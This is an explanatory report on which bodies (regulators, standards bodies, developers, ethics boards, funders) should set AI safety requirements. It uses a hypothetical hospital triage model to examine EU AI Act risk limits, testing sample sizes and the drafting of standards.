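# Who should specify AI safety requirements: regulators, standards bodies, ethics boards, developers and funders

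## What does specifying a safety requirement involve, and who takes part?

An AI safety requirement is a condition that an AI system, or the company behind it, must meet to keep a stated risk within a stated limit. Legislators usually write only general aims, such as that a system should be accurate or that its remaining risks should be acceptable. Someone else then has to specify what each aim means, precisely enough to test.

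The European Union's AI Act supplies much of the vocabulary. It places heavy duties on high-risk systems. These are AI systems whose use the Act lists as needing strict safeguards, such as credit scoring or emergency triage, and AI in products, such as medical devices, that already need an outside assessor's approval. *Article 3*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market under its own name, from the deployer, which uses the system in its work. The high-risk duties do not apply yet. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

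In the European Commission's text of the Act, *Article 9*, on risk management, requires providers to reduce risks until what remains "is judged to be acceptable". It sets no numerical limit and doesn't specify who makes that judgement. Providers must also test the system against metrics and probability thresholds fixed in advance, but the article doesn't specify who fixes them. Schuett's *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), which was based on the draft law, defines acceptable risk as the level that people accept in a given context, based on the current values of society. Under that definition, testing alone cannot settle whether a risk is acceptable, because a test can measure how often a system fails, but the acceptable failure rate depends on society's values.

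### Six tasks and one example

A hypothetical company of 20 people sells hospitals a model for the emergency department. The model ranks waiting patients by urgency, using what a nurse records on arrival (age, complaint, pulse, blood pressure). The company is the provider and each hospital is a deployer. The model's worst failure is to put a critically ill patient far down the queue. The figures that follow are also hypothetical.

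Someone has to set the tolerable level of risk, which specialists call the risk acceptance criterion. Suppose a hospital sees 50,000 emergency patients a year, of whom 1,000 are critical. If the triage model misses 1 per cent of the critical patients, ten people a year wait when they should not. A limit of zero is hardly practical, because a model can avoid nearly all misses only by ranking almost everybody as urgent, and then critical patients have to wait with everyone else. Whoever sets the limit has to weigh some patients' safety against other patients' waiting time and the hospital's staffing.

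Writing that limit as a testable requirement is a separate task. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall point out in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) that a probability depends on the event being counted. The same ten misses amount to a 1 in 5,000 chance for each person who walks in, a 1 in 100 chance for each critical patient, and a near certainty of at least one miss during the year. A seller would presumably quote the lowest figure. A usable requirement has to fix which patients count as critical, who decides that afterwards, how low a ranking counts as a miss, and how confident the tester must be. Confidence depends on sample size. If the company runs its model on 300 critical cases and sees no misses, it can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that the true rate is below about 1 per cent, which could still mean nearly ten missed patients a year.

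Even a carefully drafted requirement leaves questions open, such as whether a patient who deteriorates in the waiting room counts as a miss, whether the limit applies separately to children, and whether the company must retest after every update. Clarifying the requirement means answering these questions for a particular system. In principle this leaves the requirement unchanged, but a lenient answer can loosen a limit just as changing the number would.

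The company then has to meet the requirement through its training data and design, and the hospital has to use the model as intended. Somebody must check that both have done so. Somebody also has to pay for all of this, including clinicians' hours to label the test cases, lawyers' advice and an assessor's fee. Paying counts as a sixth task because whoever pays for work can often influence how it turns out.

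### The parties and their powers

Legislators and regulators act through law. A parliament can ban a product or set conditions for its sale. Regulators, such as the European Commission and the national market surveillance authorities, issue guidance, investigate products and order corrections.

Standards bodies bring together experts, many of them from industry, to agree on technical documents. Companies can choose whether to follow a standard, but a European one can gain legal weight. Once the EU has cited a harmonised standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to comply with the law.

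Developers and deployers get much of their power over safety requirements from building and using the systems. A developer decides what to build and release, a deployer such as a hospital decides whether to buy it, and the two can write safety terms into their contract. Frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose models, also publish frontier safety frameworks. These are their own policies on which capabilities trigger which safeguards.

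An ethics board is a group that an organisation sets up to promote its own ethical conduct. Depending on its charter, it can advise the organisation or veto its decisions.

External auditors check whether a company's controls work as stated. The company usually hires them, so their power depends on their contract and on how seriously outsiders take their report. A notified body, which is an assessor designated by a national authority under EU law, has more power because some products cannot go on sale without its approval.

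Investors and grant-makers can impose safety requirements only on those who need their money. An investor can make a safety condition part of a financing deal, and a grant-maker can attach one to a research grant. Grant-makers can also pay for outside scrutiny of developers.

### How many critical patients may the model miss?

Under EU law, specifying a safety requirement begins with classifying the system. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two routes for triage software. If it is a medical device that needs a notified body's approval, it is high-risk as a regulated product; otherwise it is high-risk as a listed use. The Commission's example of a listed use is a system that prioritises emergency patients without any clinical assessment or diagnosis. A model that reads pulse and blood pressure looks more like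 a medical device. The lawyer Nils Lölfing, interviewed in Eglovitch's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* (2026), puts the threshold for outside approval at roughly Class IIa, one step above the simple devices that makers certify themselves. The high-risk rules still apply directly to medical devices after the 2026 amendments to the AI Act, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026).

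The company could try to claim an exemption, since the Act lets a provider exempt a listed system that poses no significant risk. The draft guidelines give the example of a tool that only gathers casualties' locations and body temperatures for the commander at an emergency site. A model that ranks patients is unlikely to qualify, because it evaluates them.

None of this sets a miss rate. *Article 15* in the European Commission's edition requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and has the provider declare the level in the instructions for use. *Recital 74*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, ties "appropriate" to the intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. Standards might eventually specify a rate, but according to European Parliament Research, only one harmonised standard for the Act had appeared by October 2026, and it concerns quality management. *Article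 26* requires the hospital to follow the instructions, assign competent staff to oversee the model, monitor it, and suspend its use if it seems to present a risk, but does not require it to choose the miss rate. In practice, then, the company would propose the rate, and a notified body might reject it before the sale, or a market surveillance authority afterwards.

A purely voluntary regime is hypothetical for a triage model like this one, because medical-device law already covers much clinical software. Under such a regime, the hospital would negotiate a maximum miss rate with the supplier. It could write that rate into the purchase contract and demand compensation if the model exceeded it. In *AI Governance Roundtable #1*, the record of a discussion that AI Singapore convened among industry, government and academia, Norhashim says that because banks are directly liable for failures in their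 AI systems, they already negotiate specific terms with developers. The participants were less hopeful about buyers who have few suppliers to choose from and must accept the offered terms or go without. An insurer might push for a maximum miss rate on the hospital's behalf, but insurers need good information about a risk to price it, and a new model has little history. If nobody asks for a maximum, the contract won't include one, and patients are not party to the contract either way.

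The quickest way to decide how much risk is acceptable is to use the company's own policy. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives an example of a safety case, which is a documented argument that a system is safe enough to use. An organisation has a risk threshold of 0.25, and its testing and field data yield a score of 0.18, so the system is acceptable for deployment. The conclusion follows from the threshold, but if the same managers choose the threshold and oversee the scoring, nothing prevents them from raising the threshold to 0.30 when a launch is at stake. Large companies do revise their risk tolerance for commercial reasons. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, cite Google's announcement that it would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it accepts, to keep up with OpenAI.

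A company can guard against this by dividing the work among its staff. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models requires providers to allocate four responsibilities for systemic risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance (European Commission, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, 2026). The code does not cover a maker of triage software, and in a firm of 20 the same two or three people would probably hold all four responsibilities.

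The other tasks change hands between the regimes as well.

| Task | EU AI Act | Purely voluntary regime | Company's own policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the tolerable miss rate | Company proposes; assessor or authority may object | Hospital and company bargain, or nobody does | Managers |
| Write the testable requirement | Standards bodies; the company until they finish | Whoever drafts the contract | Engineers |
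| Clarify it | Commission, through guidelines | The two parties; a court if they fall out | Managers |
| Meet it | Company, and hospital in its use of the model | Company, and hospital as far as the contract says | Company |
| Check it | Notified body for some devices; otherwise mainly the company | An auditor, if the hospital insists | Company staff |
| Pay | Company first, then hospitals through the price | As the contract provides | Company and its investors |

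### Three tests for holding a task

Three tests help to judge who should be responsible for a task. Knowledge means understanding the system and its setting well enough to do the work. Legitimacy means having a right to decide for the people who bear the risk, whether through election, a legal mandate or those people's consent. Freedom from conflicts of interest means that the party does not gain or lose by the answer. All three have a basis in Fraser and Bello y Villarino's argument about the draft Act. They wrote that judgements of acceptable risk are value judgements, that the people who make them need both capability and civic legitimacy, and that commercial providers have an interest in resolving doubts in favour of lower costs.

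The tests carry different weight for different tasks. Engineers need no democratic mandate to meet a requirement, but whoever checks their work needs independence above all. Legitimacy matters most in setting the tolerable failure rate, so *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes that a public authority set that rate before engineers start testing, similar to aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

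No party passes all three, partly because people learn most about a system by building, selling or using it, and each of those activities gives them a stake in the answer. The triage company knows its model better than anyone and profits from a lenient limit. When providers choose their own method of measurement, they may engage in what Gasiola and colleagues call "risk hacking", for example by collecting very little data and then assigning a probability of zero to any harm they have not observed. If the company tested only 30 critical cases and saw no misses, it could report a miss rate of zero, although the result would be consistent with more than 90 missed patients a year at the hospital described above. The hospital knows its patients and owes them care, but it also wants shorter queues and lower costs, and it may be unable to inspect the model.

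Parliaments and the regulators they empower have the best claim to decide on behalf of patients, but their weakness is limited knowledge. Participants in the discussion that Norhashim recorded worried that regulators lack experience with AI, and governments also have an interest in not driving innovation elsewhere. The knowledge problem is greater for the most capable models, because dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly, as *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) argues. The paper proposes requiring developers to report to regulators and having outside experts examine the models. It still judges self-regulation unlikely to suffice, even though several contributors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

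Standards bodies know engineering well, but their authority to settle questions of value is disputed. Fraser and Bello y Villarino describe the bodies' members as typically technology industry insiders with little experience of human rights. *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making* (2022) denies that standards bodies legitimately represent society. It adds that where a standard is vague, the provider has to make the value judgement.

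The remaining parties have trouble with independence, legitimacy or both. A company appoints its ethics board and usually pays its auditor, and an investor earns more if the product sells. A grant-maker may have no stake in the product, but patients did not choose the grant-maker, and it seldom has first-hand knowledge of a hospital's queue.

Patients bear the risk but perform none of the six tasks. They would not pass every test either, since few could assess a statistical threshold and each has an interest in their own place in the queue. Fraser and Bello y Villarino wanted affected groups to have a say in what counts as acceptable. They reported that too little money, restrictive membership rules and low standing once they join make it hard for these groups to take part in standards work.

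## Who should decide how much risk is acceptable?

Testing alone cannot show how many missed patients are too many, so somebody must first choose a limit for the triage model. That limit determines how accurate the model must become, how many cases the company must test, what evidence an assessor can demand, and when the hospital must stop using the model. If the limit is too loose, the model will harm more patients than the public would accept, even if everyone does their part properly.

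*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes the value judgements behind a limit on acceptable risk. Whoever sets the limit has to weigh harms against benefits and decide how far the expense of a safety measure can justify leaving it out. They also have to decide whether it is worse to block a safe system or release a dangerous one when the estimates are uncertain. A clinician might predict how much longer patients would wait under a stricter limit on missed cases, but that prediction doesn't settle how to weigh the interests of the patients who would be missed against everyone else's.

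Regulators in other industries have set very different limits on acceptable risk. Koessler and colleagues cite a comparison of limits on the annual probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people. Britain's Health and Safety Commission accepts one in a million for transporting dangerous substances, while the Swiss environment office rejects even one in a billion for tunnels and fixed installations. These activities bring different benefits and cost different amounts to make safer, which may explain part of the gap. Even so, nobody could have derived either limit from accident statistics without also judging what those benefits are worth.

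### Limits on risk and limits on capability

A risk acceptance criterion limits how likely a harm of a given severity may be. In the UK nuclear industry, for example, a member of the public's risk of death from a plant is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Industries with two such limits usually require operators to keep reducing any risk between them until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth, a rule known as ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable").

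What a risk limit covers matters as much as its number. American regulators once limited the risk from a rocket launch to 30 in a million for each of three dangers: explosive debris, toxic release and blast. They later replaced these with one limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which left the total about the same. If they had instead let companies divide each danger into ten and applied the old limit to each part, the total allowed risk would have been ten times higher.

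Frontier developers' safety frameworks mostly use capability thresholds instead. These are abilities, such as giving usable instructions for acquiring a biological weapon, that trigger extra safeguards. A capability threshold doesn't account for how many people would attempt an attack, whether they could get access to the model, or how well the authorities could stop them. Koessler and colleagues still recommend that developers rely mainly on capability thresholds for now, because testers can measure a capability far more reliably than anyone can estimate the chance of an attack.

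One proposal is to work backwards from the harm. The developer would choose a tolerable level of risk, trace how a model could cause the harm, estimate how capable a model would have to be to exceed that level of risk, and set the capability threshold there. If the developer skips the first step, its threshold still implies some tolerable level of risk, but outsiders cannot know what it is. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) adds that when a threshold has no direct link to a concrete harm, it is harder to justify the safeguards or judge how strong they should be.

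### A public limit followed by a test

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl propose that a public authority set the tolerable failure rate before testing begins, which separates the value judgement from the engineering. The authority would publish this rate, called δ (delta), and work with the developer to define the range of conditions in which the limit applies. For the triage model, these might include mistyped ages and noisy pulse readings. The developer would then test the model and calculate, at a stated confidence level, an upper bound on its failure rate. The model would be certified only if that bound was no higher than δ. Testers need no access to the model's inner workings, so an outside assessor could repeat the test. The developer would have to repeat it after every material update.

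Levy and Perl write that choosing δ "cannot be accomplished by engineers or left to self-certification", because nothing in a system's behaviour or training data implies a value for it. They compare δ to a speed limit, which reflects how many accidents a society will tolerate for the sake of mobility and does not make every driver safe. A developer that picks its own δ makes the same kind of trade-off inside the design, where the people affected cannot see or contest it.

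This reasoning shows that δ is a value judgement, but companies can make value judgements too. The case for excluding them also needs the premise, which Levy and Perl adopt, that the process for choosing δ must be defensible to the people the system affects. A company that chooses in private, with revenue at stake, would struggle to meet that condition. Levy and Perl do not specify what process would meet it.

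Their main precedent is aviation's limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing. As Ziosi and colleagues point out, the US Federal Aviation Administration, not individual companies, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. This is good evidence that a public authority can set a demanding limit and an industry can work to it.

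Testing alone is weak evidence of compliance. An aircraft would have to fly for about three billion hours, or some 340,000 years, without a failure to demonstrate a rate of one failure per billion flight hours with 95 per cent confidence. Aviation standards instead require manufacturers to analyse how critical each function is and to document the whole development of its software. This works because engineers can inspect ordinary code and check it against its requirements, but they cannot yet inspect a large neural network in the same way.

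### What a stricter limit costs to prove

A simple calculation lies behind the figure of about 300 failure-free cases for a 1 per cent limit. Suppose the triage model's true miss rate is exactly δ and the test cases are independent of one another. The chance that it ranks *n* critical patients correctly in a row is (1 − δ)ⁿ. The company needs enough cases to make such a lucky run improbable. If it wants 95 per cent confidence, the chance must be no more than 5 per cent, which gives:

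*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − δ)

For the hospital with 1,000 critical patients a year, the choice of δ has these consequences:

| Limit on misses (δ) | Missed patients a year at the limit | Test cases needed, with no misses | Time the hospital takes to see that many critical patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 299 | Under 4 months |
| 0.1% | 1 | 2,995 | 3 years |
| 0.01% | 1 every ten years | 29,956 | 30 years |

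Each tenfold cut in δ requires about ten times as many cases. If a clinician needed ten minutes to label each case, labelling would take 50 hours for the loosest limit in the table and about 5,000 for the strictest. A company of 20 people could probably collect 299 cases from one hospital, but for 29,956 it would need a year of records from 30 hospitals of that size. Whoever picks δ therefore influences which companies can afford to compete. A small company has a reason to argue for 1 per cent even if its model is much better than that, because it may be unable to pay for the cases needed to prove it.

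A test that allows no misses also fails many good models. A model with a true miss rate of 0.5 per cent, half the limit, would get through 299 cases without a miss only about 22 per cent of the time. The authority could allow one miss and keep the same confidence level by raising the sample to 473 cases. It could not safely allow unlimited retries, because a model that misses 1 per cent of critical patients has a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck, and ten attempts on fresh samples raise that to 40 per cent. A company that certifies itself could report only the attempt that passed.

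The formula also assumes that the cases are independent and match real use. Records from one hospital in one winter may fail both conditions, since the same nurses took the readings and the same wave of influenza brought in many of the patients. If the model has a weakness that this hospital's patients seldom expose, more records from there will not reveal it.

Even a random sample can miss a serious failure. Suppose that one condition accounts for 1 in 500 critical cases and the model misses it every time. A sample of 299 critical cases has a 55 per cent chance of including no patient with that condition. The model could pass, and its true overall miss rate could be below 1 per cent, while everyone with the condition goes to the back of the queue. An authority could protect such groups by setting separate limits for them. Koessler and colleagues mention that American oil and gas facilities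 must observe stricter limits for vulnerable groups in places like schools, hospitals and prisons. But each separate limit needs its own sample, and a single hospital might take more than a century to collect 299 cases of a rare condition.

Levy and Perl's procedure is more elaborate. Their tools, RoMA and gRoMA, start from inputs that the model already classifies correctly, make many slightly altered copies of each, and estimate how often an alteration would cause an error. This calculation would leave out any critical patient whom the model misranks from the start, so the triage company would still need a plain test on fresh cases. The final bound uses Hoeffding's inequality, a general and very conservative formula for how far an average can differ from the true value. Under that formula, a triage test with no failures would need about 15,000 cases for a δ of 1 per cent and 1.5 million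 for 0.1 per cent.

Precision is a further problem. RoMA estimates rare errors by fitting a bell curve to the model's confidence scores, and Levy and Perl acknowledge that the guarantee fails when the scores do not fit the curve. That often happens when testers introduce random typing errors into a language model's input. In such cases, RoMA's estimates were still within 0.17 percentage points of the rate found by exact counting. This is encouraging for a limit of 1 per cent, but it offers little support for the limit of one in a billion that Levy and Perl apply to a hypothetical automatic braking system, because an error of that size is more than a million times larger than the limit.

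### Choosing a limit without an accident record

If the hospital's staff record every miss, they will know within months roughly how often the triage model fails. Nobody has a comparable record for the most severe risks from frontier models, such as help with a biological attack, and the common objection to numerical limits is that a rate cannot be derived without one. Levy and Perl concede that this problem extends to acute clinical triage, where AI is replacing human instinct and society has never agreed on a tolerable failure rate.

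The objection is a weaker argument against choosing a limit than it first appears. Koessler and colleagues found that regulators have often looked at the risks people accept in ordinary life, such as driving, or copied limits from other industries. Many use a figure of one in a million per year for an individual's risk of death. When American nuclear regulators set their safety goals in 1983, they compared nuclear power with coal, the competing source of electricity. A society could use similar comparisons to decide, before AI had caused any deaths, how much added risk of death from AI it would tolerate.

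Estimating whether a model stays within the limit is much harder. The sample-size formula doesn't work for deliberate misuse, because attackers don't choose their requests at random but search for ones that make the safeguards fail. Ziosi and colleagues cite a public competition that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on models from leading companies. A model that fails on one random request in 10,000 may fail nearly every time for someone who has found the right wording.

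Koessler and colleagues call regulators "the most legitimate actors" to define these limits. Regulators also have intelligence about malicious actors that developers lack, although developers know more about their models and how people use them. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likewise opposes leaving risk tolerances to industry alone. It cites a survey in which 51 to 78 per cent of AI experts agreed that third parties should set the thresholds, but "third parties" could include bodies other than regulators.

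Without an accident record, a regulator would have to check each developer's estimates in detail and perhaps make its own. Koessler and colleagues would let the limit inform decisions without determining them. If an estimate exceeded the limit, the developer might have to notify the regulator or commission more outside tests, and the regulator might get a veto. This seems a sensible use of an unreliable number, but it gives the regulator a lot of discretion, so the published limit would constrain developers less than the aviation limit does. Governments have also been slow to set limits. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, they said they would identify thresholds for severe risks from frontier AI. According to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), no authoritative and universally accepted set has appeared.

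Supporters of public deliberation think a regulator's decision is not enough. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) contends that AI companies and safety-focused organisations have taken over life-and-death decisions that require democratic deliberation, and have skewed the tolerable level of risk by appealing to an arms race. Levy and Perl call for structured public deliberation on failure rates for each category of high-risk AI. They argue that this process must create a consensus because there is no existing one to record.

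That reply addresses how to choose a limit, but not how to estimate the risk. A panel of patients and clinicians could compare missing ten patients a year with missing one, and hear how much longer everyone would wait under the stricter limit. It could also say how much risk of a biological attack it would tolerate, but it couldn't tell whether a particular model exceeded that level. People might also struggle to agree on a limit, because they differ on how much weight to give future generations or how cautious to be about uncertain dangers. Koessler and colleagues answer that developers already settle these questions implicitly whenever they release a model, so waiting for agreement leaves the decision to developers.

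Experts are most useful for estimating the risk. They can break an attack into steps and assess each one separately. For a biological weapon, the steps might be having the idea, then acquiring, growing, formulating and releasing the material. Using a different assessor for each step makes it harder for anyone to steer the overall estimate towards a convenient answer. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* proposes Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked causes whose probabilities analysts update as evidence arrives. Near misses and small incidents can supply some of that evidence.

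These methods make the assumptions visible, but the results can still be far off. If assessors put the probability of each of the five steps at half its true value, the combined estimate will be 32 times too low. Being able to estimate a risk well also doesn't give anyone the right to accept it on other people's behalf. Aviation's limit is the favourite precedent, and Levy and Perl attribute it to decades of public commitment as well as expert deliberation.

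Developers can act soonest and have the best access to their own models. Koessler and colleagues encourage them to start defining risk limits now, partly because a limit fixed in advance makes it harder to decide afterwards that whatever risk they found was acceptable. But the lack of an accident record weakens the case for leaving the choice to them. When data are scarce, an optimistic risk estimate is hard to refute, and a developer that must stay within a fixed limit has an incentive to produce one.

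Competition adds to the problem because some developers judge a new model by how much risk it adds to what rivals' models already pose. If each developer does this, every release can seem to add little risk while the total keeps rising. A shared limit set from outside would prevent this if it covered the total. Developers could at least ask others what level of risk they would accept, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reports that at least one developer scored zero on this.

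### Whom the public trusts

Americans give regulators and independent experts some support in polls, but their answers depend heavily on the wording. Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) reports a May survey of 1,002 registered voters by two polling firms. Fifty-four per cent said the technology industry should have "a great deal" of responsibility for regulating AI, 51 per cent said the same of the federal government and 39 per cent of state governments. The margin of error was 3 points, so industry's lead over the federal government means little.

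The order was different when respondents in Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) picked the three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI. Independent experts outside government and the industry came first with 48 per cent, ahead of a new federal agency with 33 per cent. AI companies and an international organisation each got 21 per cent, and 17 per cent trusted none of the options. The two results are compatible, since people can think companies ought to carry responsibility without trusting them to write the rules.

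Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also found distrust of the companies. Seventy-four per cent of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 86 per cent supported requiring the companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) gives the sample as 1,202 adults, surveyed from 24 to 27 September, with a margin of error of 3.5 points.

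These questions were about regulation and safety standards in general, not about who should choose a tolerable failure rate. People who favour independent experts may therefore want those experts to set the limit or only to check that companies meet it. A public authority also cannot assume that people will trust it to choose. In CBS News' *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026), two-thirds of the 2,064 adults surveyed thought that government policy certainly or probably would not ensure appropriate use of AI.

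## How much detail should the law contain, and who writes the rest?

If a public authority required the triage model to miss no more than 1 per cent of critical patients, someone would still have to define the terms and set the test conditions. A parliament could write all of these details into law, or it could require only that the model be accurate and leave the details to a regulator, a standards body or the company.

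### Principles and rules

A general requirement is called a principle, and a detailed one is called a rule. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares the two for frontier AI. It gives as an example of a principle that frontier systems should be safe and secure, and as an example of a rule that developers must test models for dangerous capabilities using a set protocol.

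Rules give companies certainty and are easier to enforce. If a rule requires the triage company to test its model on 299 critical cases from at least three hospitals, the company knows when it has done enough, and an inspector can count the cases. But rules go out of date, and they encourage companies to meet the wording of a requirement rather than its purpose. This rule would be little help once the company added a feature that reads nurses' handwritten notes. The company could also satisfy it by choosing three hospitals whose patients are unusually easy to triage.

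A principle covers the new feature and the easy hospitals without amendment. It also suits a regulator that knows what result it wants but not which practice would achieve it. But a company cannot be sure in advance whether it has done enough, and a regulator that disagrees has to show why that particular system falls short, which takes more expert staff than counting cases does.

Schuett and colleagues treat principles and rules as two ends of a spectrum. Legislators can decide where on the spectrum to place each requirement and change that later. For frontier AI, they recommend starting near the principles end, although some requirements could be rules from the outset. Regulators and third parties would closely monitor how developers comply, and governments would urgently build up regulators' expertise. The law would probably come to include more rules over time.

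This advice rests on seven assumptions. The risks are poorly understood and change quickly, and many safety practices are still new, so a detailed rule might lock in a bad one. Developers are best placed to invent better practices, but their incentives differ from the public interest, so someone has to oversee them. Regulators lack expertise and information, and are better at judging what a company has done than at writing detailed instructions. Frontier developers can cope with legal uncertainty. The paper accepts that more rules might be preferable if these assumptions are wrong.

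Some of them do not hold for the triage company. Clinicians have sorted emergency patients by urgency for decades, so the main danger is familiar even if the software is new. A 20-person firm is also less able to cope with legal uncertainty than a frontier developer with its own legal department. Both points favour more detailed rules for triage software than for frontier models. For either kind of system, oversight matters as much as the principles. If a legislature adopts the principles but delays funding an expert regulator, companies end up judging their own compliance.

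### From the AI Act to a technical standard

EU product law has combined principles and rules since 1985, when the "New Approach" limited legislation to essential requirements and left the technical details to European standards. The AI Act does the same for high-risk systems, setting principles such as an appropriate level of accuracy and leaving standards bodies to write the rules. A company may ignore a standard if it can show in another way that it meets the law.

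The European Commission described the process in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Commission starts by sending the standards bodies a request. It sent the first one for AI in 2023, before the EU adopted the Act, and an amended version in 2025. The Commission's published answers to common questions list ten areas for the standards to cover, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity.

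The request went to CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are the national standards bodies. CEN covers most industries, and CENELEC covers electrical engineering. They had already set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021, and its experts write the drafts. Anyone who wants to join must apply through a national standards body. Seven Commission officials attend meetings as observers, explain the law and comment on drafts, but they have no vote and do not write the text. A finished draft goes to a public enquiry, in which anyone can comment, and then normally to a formal vote of the national bodies.

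The Commission then reviews the standard against a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC. The checklist requires, among other things, clear wording and reproducible tests. In February 2025, about a dozen officials tried out this review on all the drafts that existed by then. They found problems with the standards' level of detail, structure and scope, and with how they fitted together. The Commission can refuse to endorse a standard, but it says it has no power over the technical content as long as the drafters have followed the correct procedure and the text matches the law.

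If a standard passes, the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, and providers that follow it gain a presumption of conformity. This shifts the burden of proof to the authority. Suppose a market surveillance authority suspects that the triage model misses too many children. Without a cited standard on accuracy, the company has to show that the model's accuracy is appropriate. If the company has followed such a standard, the authority has to show that it isn't. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models does not give developers this advantage.

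After the citation, a member state or the European Parliament can lodge a formal objection if it thinks the standard falls short of the law. The Commission, which also approved the standard, then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. A patients' organisation would have to persuade a government or the Parliament to object.

In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice held that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law because of its legal effects, even though a private body writes it. The Commission must therefore monitor the drafting in detail and check the final text. The Commission told the Ombudsman that since the ruling it has revised its template for requests, written guidance for the officials who check standards, and become more involved in committee meetings.

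### What Article 9 leaves to the drafters

Article 9 of the AI Act requires the risk from each hazard, and from the system overall, to be acceptable. It also requires a provider to identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and to reduce them through design as far as technically feasible. Whoever turns these requirements into a standard has to make several value judgements.

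The writers of a standard can decide which mistakes a company should foresee. A nurse might type a pulse of 50 instead of 150, or a crowded hospital might start sending home everyone the model ranks lowest. If the standard treats the hospital's practice as foreseeable, the company has to guard against a use it never intended.

Drafters also have to decide how expensive required safety measures can be. For example, a second model that checks every ranking might halve the misses but double the price. This would be technically feasible, but Article 9 does not specify whether a company may leave it out on the grounds that hospitals would not pay for it.

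Some choices involve harms of different kinds. Retraining the model might reduce misses overall but make them more common among patients from one ethnic minority. Engineers can measure both effects, but whether the overall reduction justifies the extra misses in that group is a question about equal treatment.

When the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry into the AI standards, she pointed out in her letter to the Commission that the drafters face broad discretionary choices as well as technical ones (Anjinho, 2025).

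JTC 21 can handle the word "acceptable" in two ways. It can put a limit, or a method for calculating one, into the standard, in which case a private committee makes the value judgement for the whole EU. Or it can require each provider to choose and document its own limit, which leaves the judgement to the company. ISO 14971, the international risk-management standard for medical devices, takes the second approach. It sets no acceptable level of risk and requires the manufacturer to define its own criteria. A maker of triage software may already work this way.

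The Commission's checklist does not resolve the problem. A standard should neither interpret the law nor leave room for arbitrary choices. Drafters can meet both requirements when they describe how a system must log its decisions, but not when they define acceptable risk, because any text precise enough to remove the choice also interprets the law. The Commission could reject a standard that ignored fundamental rights altogether, but it would struggle to reject a 1 per cent limit on misses in favour of 0.5 per cent, because the Act contains no figure against which to judge them.

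Under Levy and Perl's proposal, a public authority would first choose the tolerable failure rate, and the standards body would then deal only with sampling, definitions and test methods. The Commission could in principle state such a rate in its request for standards, but the Act does not require it to.

### Late standards and postponed duties

CEN and CENELEC missed the 2025 deadline for the AI standards. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes the exceptional measures their technical boards agreed on in October 2025 to have the key standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts, then pass them to the working groups for final comments. If the public enquiry on a draft went well, the national bodies would skip the formal vote.

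Anyone can still comment during the enquiry, and the boards consulted the European organisations that represent consumers, workers, small firms and environmental groups. But the measures weaken the public's influence on the first version of each standard. When the national bodies skip the vote, JTC 21 will deal with the enquiry comments in the next version. For instance, a patients' group might object that the accuracy standard sets no separate limit for children. Even if the committee agreed, the Commission could cite the uncorrected version in the meantime, and providers could then rely on it.

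The European Commission considered whether ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems published in 2023, could serve for the quality management duty in Article 17 of the AI Act. Adopting it might have saved time. According to its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission ruled the standard unsuitable because its management system and the one the Act requires differ fundamentally in purpose and in their concept of risk. ISO/IEC 42001 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty, which an organisation can assess against its own objectives, while the Act defines it as the probability and severity of harm. Under the ISO definition, the company might meet all its objectives even as patients died, if nobody ever discovered the triage model's misses.

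Rejecting the international standard meant JTC 21 had to spend time writing a new one. The decision is the best evidence so far that the Commission's review is substantive. A company could have obtained a certificate for a well-run management system that was not primarily designed to protect the people affected, and the Commission refused to treat such a certificate as compliance with the Act.

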